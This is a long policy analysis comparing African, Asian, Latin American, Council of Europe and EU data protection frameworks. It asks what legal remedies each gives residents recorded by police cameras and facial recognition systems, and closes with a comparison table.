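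The African Union's official list of signatures and ratifications (2024) shows that countries were slow to ratify the convention. Senegal deposited the first ratification in August 2016, more than two years after adoption, and no other country followed for another nineteen months. After that, the union received two or three ratifications a year. The time countries took to deposit ratifications they had already approved caused little of the delay. Cape Verde took almost fifteen months to do so, but the fifteenth country approved the convention only on 19 April 2023, less than three weeks before the final deposit.

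Most of the delay therefore came from governments that did not ratify. EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force* notes that none of the continent's major powers had ratified by then, naming Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia. Signing signals support but does not make a state a party. Benin was the first to sign, in January 2015, but had still not ratified by July 2024.

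The convention's structure is one likely reason. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) argues that combining electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity in one treaty created a hurdle, because African countries generally legislate on data protection and cybersecurity separately and define cybercrime differently. A government that likes the data chapter must also examine its contract law and criminal code. That review may involve three or four ministries, any of which can hold up the whole treaty by objecting.

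Governments also had little to gain from ratifying, and states that stay out face no penalty. Ratifying gives few new powers to a country that already has a data protection law, and a country without one must write it.

The current number of ratifications is uncertain. The official list of 8 July 2024 has 16 countries: Angola, Cape Verde, Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Guinea, Mauritania, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Niger, Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Senegal, Togo and Zambia. Chatham House also gave 16 in October 2025, but Youth Democracy Cohort (2026) gives 20 for 2026 without naming the other four.

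Both figures could be right if four countries ratified within about a year, but the union had never before received more than three ratifications in a calendar year. More likely, Chatham House relied on the 2024 list, or the figure of 20 is a mistake. Four new ratifications in the two years after July 2024 would fit the earlier pace. At least 16 of the union's 55 members have ratified, and the number may have reached 20.

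In October 2025, Janet Ramatoulie Sallah-Njie, vice-chair of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, urged governments to ratify the convention to curb unchecked digital surveillance, according to allAfrica's *Gambia*. She was speaking in The Gambia, which had signed the convention but not ratified it.

### The trade protocol and the texts that bind nobody

The African Continental Free Trade Area is an agreement to lower trade barriers across the continent. African heads of state added a protocol on digital trade in February 2024 and an annex on cross-border data transfers a year later. The protocol needs 22 ratifications to take effect and did not yet have them when the annex was adopted.

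Once in force, the protocol will require parties to allow data transfers for digital trade and to maintain a legal framework for personal data. It will also limit their power to make companies from other member countries store data locally. Governments may restrict transfers for a legitimate public policy aim or for essential security, if the restriction is not disguised protectionism. The annex sets out more detailed conditions.

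The protocol will do little for someone recorded by a street camera. It gives the right to move data to businesses from participating countries, so a Chinese supplier gains no claim to Nairobi's footage. A government could also cite security to keep police data in the country. The protocol could matter indirectly by adding to commercial pressure for data protection laws, similar to the pressure Pakistan already faces.

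The Southern African Development Community (SADC), a bloc of 16 countries, has a Model Law on Data Protection, a ready-made statute that national parliaments can adopt in whole or in part. It sets out principles and individual rights and provides for a regulator, but it has no legal force in a country until parliament adopts it. Two SADC members, Namibia and Mozambique, still have no general data protection law more than a decade after the model appeared.

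The African Union's Data Policy Framework, endorsed in 2022, encourages members to adopt compatible data rules, set up independent regulators and let data move safely between countries. The union's Continental AI Strategy, endorsed in July 2024, recommends national AI strategies and safeguards for 2025 to 2030. Residents cannot sue to enforce either document, but an official who wants reform can use them to show a reluctant finance minister that the country's own government endorsed the idea of a funded regulator.

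The African Commission may add another text of this kind. In April 2026, it had draft guidelines on data, in which it warned that the dominance of transnational technology companies makes national laws harder to apply (ACHPR, 2026). The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, but judges and lawyers can use them to interpret human rights treaties.

### How the regulators work together

Africa's data protection authorities formed a continental network in 2016. It lets them share experience and coordinate positions, but it cannot investigate a company or overrule a national regulator. Some authorities also cooperate in smaller groups. Morocco's regulator, the CNDP (2026), reports that it created a network with authorities from the Sahel in Dakhla in July 2024, and that they met again in Marrakech in January 2026. Chad, Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso took part. The last three have left ECOWAS,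 but they still have a forum for cooperation on data protection through this network.

In May 2026 Morocco and Nigeria signed a cooperation agreement in Abidjan, according to the CNDP (2026). Agreements like this could help regulators oversee city cameras because the same few suppliers sell to many governments. If Nigeria's regulator found that a contract let a supplier's engineers keep permanent access to police footage, it could warn its Moroccan counterpart to look for the same clause. However, few regulators are known to have inspected a police camera network, so they may have few findings to share.

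### What a resident could do about an unlawful camera

If police film a woman in the street and match her face against a database when no law or regulation authorises this, her options depend on her country. Whether that country has ratified the Malabo Convention matters less than one might expect.

Senegal is one of the better places to bring a complaint. It ratified the Malabo Convention in 2016, belongs to ECOWAS and has had a data protection law since 2008. The woman can start with the national data protection authority, which the government must consult before it creates police files. If that fails, she can go to a national court. Senegal's constitution ranks ratified and published treaties above ordinary statutes, provided the other parties also apply them, so her lawyer could cite Malabo directly. The articles on access and correction are easier to rely on because they are written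 as personal rights. Many others begin with "Each State Party shall", and a judge may decide that they create duties only between governments.

The convention gives her no further recourse, because Article 34 provides only for states to settle disputes about it, through negotiation, mediation or similar means. But she can take Senegal to the ECOWAS Court of Justice, which hears human rights complaints from individuals without requiring them to try the national courts first. She could rely there on the right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and on the ECOWAS Act.

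In a related field, the ECOWAS Court found that Senegal violated freedom of expression and the right to work by shutting down the internet and social media in June and July 2023. A technology users' association and its president, Ndiaga Gueye, brought the case. A favourable ruling may not be enough, since governments have not carried out many of the court's judgments.

A resident of Mozambique would have a much harder time, although her country has also ratified the convention. She has no general data protection law to cite and no regulator with legal power to investigate the police. Mozambique's constitution gives published treaties the force of ordinary law, so she could argue in court that the Malabo Convention already protects her. That argument would be ambitious, because the convention depends on a national authority to give permission and hear complaints. She could also cite the constitution's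 own rules on computerised data.

Someone in Mozambique whose privacy is violated has no regional court to turn to. Southern African Development Community governments suspended their tribunal in 2010, after it had ruled against Zimbabwe, and later agreed on a replacement that would hear only disputes between states. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights accepts direct complaints from individuals only against the few states that have agreed to this, and Mozambique is not one of them. The remaining option is the African Commission, which normally requires complainants to exhaust national remedies first and can only make recommendations. The treaty it applies, the African Charter, has no explicit right to privacy.

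Nigeria had signed but not ratified the Malabo Convention by July 2024, yet Nigerians have more legal options than Mozambicans. They can complain under the Data Protection Act of 2023 or go to court, where judges have begun to award damages. Mondaq's *Data Protection Case Review* describes a customer who asked a company to stop sending him marketing messages, and who won his case in February 2025 after the messages resumed when he next ordered online. In another case, the High Court of Lagos State found a bank liable and held that the Act's protections form part of the constitutional right to privacy, according to Mondaq's *A Data Privacy Breach Is Now Enforceable as a Constitutional Right*.

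Both defendants were companies. If the woman sued the police, she would face the Act's exemption for crime control, but she could still bring a constitutional claim.

A person in Nigeria could not simply rely on the Malabo Convention in court. Under section 12 of the constitution, treaties have no force of law until the National Assembly enacts them. It is less certain whether this rule also applies to the ECOWAS Act. In *Olumide Babalola L.P v Attorney General of the Federation* (2024), a lawyer asked the National Industrial Court of Nigeria to declare the ECOWAS Act enforceable in employment matters. The judge accepted that ratified labour treaties can apply there without being enacted, but called the question about the ECOWAS Act academic because there was no dispute before the court. An employee whose boss misused face scans might get that court to decide the question, but a pedestrian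 with a similar complaint would have to go to another court, where the exception for labour treaties does not apply.

The ECOWAS Court is open to Nigerians whether or not Nigeria ratifies the Malabo Convention. In an article on religious freedom, *Is the ECOWAS Community Court of Justice the answer*, Brauch (2026) names the court and the African Commission as the two traditional international options for most West Africans when their own country fails to protect them.

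Kenya has not signed or ratified the convention. Its residents have the Data Protection Act, an active regulator and judges who have stopped government identity schemes. They can also file a case with the East African Court of Justice, but only within two months of learning about the violation, and they would have to argue that Kenya broke the principles of the East African Community's treaty.

### The ECOWAS Court's data protection ruling

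The ECOWAS Court has decided at least one data protection case, though it did not concern cameras. ITEdgeNews' *ECOWAS Court to rule 15th March on suit seeking legislation* reports that in 2021 a non-governmental organisation asked the court to order Nigeria to pass a comprehensive data protection law. Nigeria then had only a 2019 regulation. The government replied with a list of a dozen laws and rules that touched on personal data, from the constitution to rules on registering telephone subscribers.

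The ECOWAS Court sided with Nigeria on 13 March 2023. *The Sweet and Sour Parts of the ECOWAS Court's Decision* quotes the judgment at length, but its author, Babalola, is not neutral because he is the lawyer who brought the case. The judges preferred a single comprehensive law but held that the ECOWAS Act does not require one. They gave more weight to what the rules protected, how the state implemented them and what redress people had than to "the optics of the framework".

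Babalola feared that the ruling would make the government complacent, but Nigeria's Data Protection Act became law three months later. While the case was pending, the government had created a data protection bureau and introduced a bill. The suit may have encouraged both steps, but the government could equally have had other reasons, such as the needs of Nigeria's banks and technology companies.

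The court's test could help or hurt someone the police have filmed. A government can pass it with a mix of older rules, but a state with an otherwise strong statute could fail if the statute exempts the police and leaves people without redress. The court also said that Nigeria's rules met the Act's aims "unless the contrary is proven", which leaves room for a claimant with evidence of a particular abuse, though that evidence would be hard to get without first seeing the police's records.

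### A dated treaty or a useful template?

According to ECOWAS, Vincent Olatunji, the head of Nigeria's data protection authority, told a regional workshop that the Malabo Convention had helped data protection laws progress across Africa. If so, part of the convention's value is in the laws that parliaments copied from it, including in countries that never ratified it.

There is little sign that ratification has led countries to pass new laws. The table below combines the official 2024 ratification list with Paradigm Initiative's list of countries without a strong data protection law in early 2026.

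| | With a data protection law | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ratified Malabo | 14 | 2 |
| Had not ratified | 30 | 9 |

About 88% of the ratifying countries have a data protection law, compared with 77% of the others. With only 16 countries in the first group, this gap could easily be due to chance. Twelve of the 14 ratifying countries with a law already had it when they ratified, which further weakens the case that ratification leads to legislation. Only Rwanda and Zambia passed theirs afterwards. Governments seem mostly to have ratified because they already agreed with the convention.

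The table does not rule out Malabo's influence on the wording of national laws, since a parliament could have used the 2014 text as a checklist without planning to ratify it. But Senegal's 2008 law and the 2010 ECOWAS Act already required an official act and the regulator's opinion before the police could create a file, so Malabo probably did more to spread these ideas beyond West Africa than to invent them. A researcher could test this by looking for unusual clauses in later laws, such as Malabo's duty to keep data usable when technology changes. The ECOWAS Act has the same clause, so finding it in a law from southern or eastern Africa would be stronger evidence of Malabo's influence than finding it in a West African one.

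The Malabo Convention is dated. It has no provisions for impact assessments or breach notification, and its list of sensitive data omits face templates. In *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention*, Diallo considers the treaty a crucial step towards compatible laws but argues that it needs continual updating. The amendment procedure makes that difficult. After the African Union's Assembly adopts an amendment, it takes effect under the same article as the original treaty, which seems to mean fifteen more ratifications. The first fifteen took almost seven years, counting from Senegal's. By contrast, ECOWAS went from an approved expert draft to an adopted revision in twenty months.

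Governments are often keener on cybercrime laws than on privacy laws, as the figures for the least developed countries suggest, so combining three subjects in one treaty might have persuaded some to accept data protection as part of the package. Mozambique and Namibia both ratified the convention in 2019, but neither has yet passed the data protection law it requires. ECOWAS kept the subjects apart from the start. Its *Journal Officiel de la CEDEAO* (2010) lists separate recommendations on personal data and electronic transactions from November 2009, so a dispute over one need not delay the other.

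The combination also has a drawback for residents. The treaty that gives people the right to see their data also requires parties to let investigating judges order the real-time recording of communications, and to criminalize some online insults, including those based on political opinion. A government could implement these provisions and postpone the data chapter, and the convention has no court to prevent this.

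Legislators drafting a bill in Namibia or South Sudan would do better to begin with a newer model, such as Kenya's Act or the revised ECOWAS Act. They should adopt the Malabo Convention's rule that police databases need a published legal basis and the regulator's prior opinion, and also require the regulator to publish that opinion. Residents would then learn about a camera system and any objections to it before the police switched it on.

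## What frameworks in Asia, Latin America and the Council of Europe provide

Governments in Southeast Asia and Latin America have mostly agreed on voluntary data protection principles rather than treaties like Africa's Malabo Convention, while a few lower-income countries have joined a Council of Europe convention. The European Union also influences laws outside its borders by making it easier for companies to send data to countries whose rules it approves.

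### Southeast Asia

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has 11 members, of which Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste are lower-income countries. ASEAN's *2016 Framework on Personal Data Protection* (2016) is the region's basic text on privacy. Under its principles, an organisation should collect personal data only with consent or where national law allows collection without it. The organisation should keep the data accurate and secure, let people see and correct it, and keep it only as long as there is a legal or business need. The framework has no special rule for biometric data, and it does not mention automated decisions, impact assessments or breach notification.

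The ministers who adopted ASEAN's framework stated that it creates no legal obligations, and a government can postpone applying it by writing to the others. The framework leaves out the police, because it does not apply to national security, public safety or "all government activities deemed suitable by a Participant to be exempted". ASEAN repeated this exemption almost word for word in a later framework on data governance. An ASEAN government need not give any reason for exempting an activity, whereas India's ministers must cite an aim such as public order to exempt an agency.

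The ASEAN framework does little to restrain governments, as Myanmar shows. Key sections of the country's law on privacy and surveillance were suspended in 2021, when a military government, the State Administration Council, came to power. The suspension did not breach the framework. According to Drew Network Asia's *ASEAN Guide to Data Protection & Cybersecurity*, lawyers generally understand those sections to be back in force under the new government of April 2026, though with significant national security exceptions. Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN in 2025, has no general data protection law.

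ASEAN has a binding agreement on electronic commerce (ASEAN, 2019), which has been in force since 2 December 2021, according to the Centre for International Law's *2019 ASEAN Agreement on Electronic Commerce*, an entry in a Singaporean treaty database. The agreement requires each member to protect the personal information of people who use electronic commerce, but the next clause exempts a member from this duty until it passes a law on the subject. The duty therefore cannot force a government to legislate, and at most discourages it from repealing a law it already has.

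The agreement covers only electronic commerce, so it would not help a woman in Phnom Penh whose face a street camera has recorded. It also excludes government procurement, so it does not apply to the purchase of the cameras. Only governments can use its dispute procedure.

ASEAN (2021) endorsed model contractual clauses, which are ready-made terms that two businesses can put into a contract when one sends data to the other across a border. Under the clauses for a controller and its processor, the processor must follow the controller's instructions, hold subcontractors to the same duties, report breaches, and return or delete the data when the contract ends. Before passing data to anyone else, the processor must also notify the controller and give the controller a chance to object.

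ASEAN's contract clauses are meant for private companies, but a city needs very similar terms from its camera supplier, and a police force could copy the wording. It should then include two clauses that ASEAN made optional. One lets the controller inspect the processor's facilities and files, and the other requires the processor to meet the controller's security standards.

The ASEAN clauses give less protection to the people in the footage. *Not So Standard Clauses* (2023), a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, finds that the European Union's equivalent gives individuals broad possibilities to enforce their rights. Under the ASEAN clauses, an individual's rights depend on which country's law the two companies choose to govern the contract.

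The Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which all 11 ASEAN members signed in Manila on 14 November 2026, will soon replace the narrower agreement on electronic commerce. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes it as the bloc's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, with common rules on data flows, cybersecurity and AI. In a statement on the end of the negotiations, ASEAN (2026) said the agreement also covers privacy and digital identity.

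Singapore's trade ministry expects the agreement to enter into force 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027, but other sources suggest it may take longer. Before the signing, a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that the text would go through domestic approval in the countries involved, and that the Philippines would have to ratify it. JETRO (2025), Japan's trade promotion agency, had expected a wait of 12 to 18 months.

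It is also unclear what the agreement requires on privacy. In September, *Civil society groups question ASEAN’s digital economy pact* (Liang, 2026) reported that campaigners wanted ASEAN to release the text and strengthen its privacy safeguards. On 15 November, the day after the signing, the text was still missing from the official page and news agency reports checked for the Taiwanese news article *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (蕃新聞, 2026).

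The agreement's stated aims are economic. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said that countries that are ready could open data flows in particular sectors first, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. The agreement could improve how banks and online shops treat personal data, but it will probably leave police cameras to national law, as ASEAN's earlier texts do.

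### Latin America

The Ibero-American Data Protection Network, a group of regulators from Latin America, Spain and Portugal, adopted a set of standards in Santiago, Chile, in June 2017. Like the model law for southern Africa, the standards are not binding, but legislators can use them as a template. They cover much more than ASEAN's principles. They treat biometric data that identifies a person as sensitive, and they provide for impact assessments, breach notification and independent authorities. They also include a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

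The standards are stricter about state exemptions than many national laws. A government may limit data protection for national or public security, but only through a statute that specifies details such as the purpose, the kinds of data and how long agencies may keep it. The limits must also be necessary and proportionate. Section 24 of Bangladesh's law would probably not meet the standards because it leaves "public interest" undefined.

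Ecuador, an upper-middle-income country, drew on both these standards and the EU's GDPR for its data protection law of May 2021. It already had a national network of street cameras, ECU 911, which Chinese companies helped to build. The law goes further than the standards on automated decisions because it covers those based "solely or partially" on automated assessments. Unlike Kenya's law, it would cover a stop by an officer who has only glanced at an alert.

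However, Ecuador's law excludes databases that state bodies use to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, so this right does not cover most police work. The police must still respect human rights standards, the law's principles and, at a minimum, legality, necessity and proportionality. A resident of Quito could argue that scanning everyone in a square is disproportionate, but she could not use the rule on automated decisions to challenge an alert. She also had no regulator to complain to for about three years, until Ecuador appointed its first data protection superintendent in 2024.

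The standards have had less effect in some of the region's poorer countries. Bolivia and Honduras, both lower-middle-income, still had no general data protection law in 2025. The network has also published a model agreement for sending data abroad, which FPF says gives individuals strong contractual protections. But those protections depend on national law, so they are weakest in countries with weak laws, where people need them most.

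### South Asia

South Asia appears to have no regional instrument on data protection. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation, whose eight members include India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka, is the obvious body to write one. It decides unanimously, and its leaders have not held a summit since 2014, largely because of tension between India and Pakistan.

The region has no human rights court either. The nearest substitute is the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints from individuals under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but only against states that have accepted the procedure. Nepal, Sri Lanka and the Maldives have accepted it, but India, Pakistan and Bangladesh have not. A resident of Kathmandu could therefore complain to the committee about a police camera after trying Nepal's courts, although the committee cannot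 enforce its findings.

### Convention 108

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It opened its data protection treaty, Convention 108, for signature in 1981, and it can invite states outside Europe to join. Three lower-income countries are parties to the treaty: Senegal since 2016, Tunisia since 2017 and Morocco since 2019. Cape Verde was a lower-middle-income country when it joined in 2018 and is now an upper-middle-income country. Argentina, Mauritius, Mexico and Uruguay have also joined. No country in South or Southeast Asia is a party.

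Convention 108 applies to public bodies as well as companies, so it covers the police. A state may depart from the main principles to protect state security or public safety or to suppress crime, but only if a law provides for this and the measure is necessary in a democratic society. The Malabo Convention sets no such test for its exceptions. But Convention 108 also lets a state declare that it will not apply the treaty to certain categories of files, which a government could use to exclude police or intelligence files.

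The Council of Europe's updated version, *Convention 108 Plus* (2018), removes that option. It also classes biometric data that identifies a person as sensitive, and requires controllers to report serious breaches and to examine the likely impact on people's rights before they start processing data.

The update gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless someone considers their views. A law can authorise exceptions if it contains suitable safeguards. Like Kenya's rule, this right offers little protection against facial recognition.

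The update also gives people a more useful right, which is to ask for the reasoning behind data processing when a controller applies the results to them, even if a human made the final decision. If the police stopped a man after a false alert, he could ask why the software had matched him, and a proper answer would presumably include the similarity score and the threshold for a match.

The police could still refuse if national law contains a valid exception. For security and policing, the update lets states make exceptions to the rights of access and explanation, the duty to give public notice, and the limits on purpose and storage. Each exception must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. States cannot waive the duties to have a lawful basis, keep data secure and assess the impact in advance. Nigeria's law exempts the police from impact assessments in criminal matters,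 so the country would probably have to change that law before joining.

States may also limit the data protection authority's powers for national security and defence, but they must keep some form of independent and effective review. Bangladesh's regulator would be unlikely to meet this requirement.

These rules were not yet in force in May 2026. The update needs 38 ratifications, and Moldova's, on 15 May, was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). Until the update takes effect, the older text binds Senegal, Tunisia and Morocco.

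Neither version of the treaty lets individuals complain to an international body, so they have to use their own country's courts and regulators. Under the update, a committee of member states would evaluate how well each party carries out the treaty and report on its work to the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers. A critical evaluation could embarrass a government, but it would not get a false alert about an individual deleted.

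Most Europeans can also go to the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a man had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The court concluded that the police had used facial recognition to identify him from pictures online and then to find him through the metro's cameras, and that this violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia had belonged to Convention 108 for years, but membership did not prevent this. A protester in Dakar or Tunis has no access to the court, because only members of the Council of Europe can join the European Convention.

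### The reward of European approval

Under the GDPR, companies can freely send personal data to a country outside the European Union if the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, a formal finding that the country protects data well enough. Without one, a company usually needs special contract clauses or another safeguard. The Commission compares the country's protection with the EU's own, so a government that wants its firms to win European business has a reason to copy the GDPR. The Commission also considers whether the country has joined Convention 108.

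The World Bank's *Data protection in development* credits the GDPR with setting off a global wave of privacy reform, often called the "Brussels effect". The hope of an EU adequacy decision can explain only part of this wave. No lower-income country is known to have received one, although the European Commission opened talks with Kenya in 2024. Governments may also copy the GDPR because it is a ready-made text that international companies know, or because lenders encourage reform. The World Bank's lending for the rules and institutions behind digital services reached US$274.4 million in 2020–2024, more than eight times the total for the previous five years.

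The reward of an EU adequacy decision does little to restrain a country's own police, because the decision protects data that arrives from Europe, mostly customer and employee information held by companies. A face template made by a street camera in Nairobi has never been in Europe, so European companies have little reason to care what happens to it. Copying the GDPR also does not bring in the EU's separate law on policing.

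European pressure sometimes affects foreign security agencies. The Commission must consider whether a foreign government can access transferred data, and the EU's highest court struck down data-transfer arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. In 2022, the US government responded with new limits on intelligence gathering and a special court to review complaints from approved foreign countries. Americans cannot use that court to complain about surveillance at home. A lower-income country could make a similar concession to Europeans without improving protections for its own residents.

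Kenyans could benefit more from another of the Commission's requirements, an independent authority that enforces the law effectively. The World Bank notes that many regulators in poorer countries lack the means to do this. If Kenya gave its regulator a secure budget to meet the requirement, the regulator could also use the money to inspect police control rooms.

### The frameworks compared

The table compares what each framework offers a resident whose face a police camera has recorded.

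| Framework | Binding force | Coverage of police use | Enforcement body | Remedy for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN data protection framework, 2016 | None | Governments may exempt the police freely | None | None |
| ASEAN e-commerce agreement, 2019 | Binds members | None; protects users of e-commerce | Dispute procedure between states | None |
| ASEAN model clauses, 2021 | Bind companies that adopt them | None | None of their own | Depends on the law the companies choose |
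| ASEAN digital economy agreement, 2026 | Binding once in force, perhaps from May 2027 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ibero-American standards, 2017 | None | Yes, but statutes may set necessary and proportionate limits | National authorities, if a law creates them | Only through national law |
| Convention 108, 1981 | Binds parties | Yes, unless a state excludes certain files | National authorities | National regulators and courts |
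| Convention 108+, 2018 | Not in force in May 2026 | Yes, with necessary and proportionate exceptions | National authorities; a committee evaluates states | National regulators and courts |
| EU adequacy decisions | Bind EU states; other countries seek them voluntarily | Mainly access to data sent from Europe | European Commission and EU courts | Mainly for people whose data came from Europe |
| African instruments | ECOWAS Act binds members and Malabo binds parties; the others bind nobody yet | Police files need a legal basis and the regulator's opinion, but other laws can make exceptions | National authorities | National courts; also the ECOWAS Court in member states |
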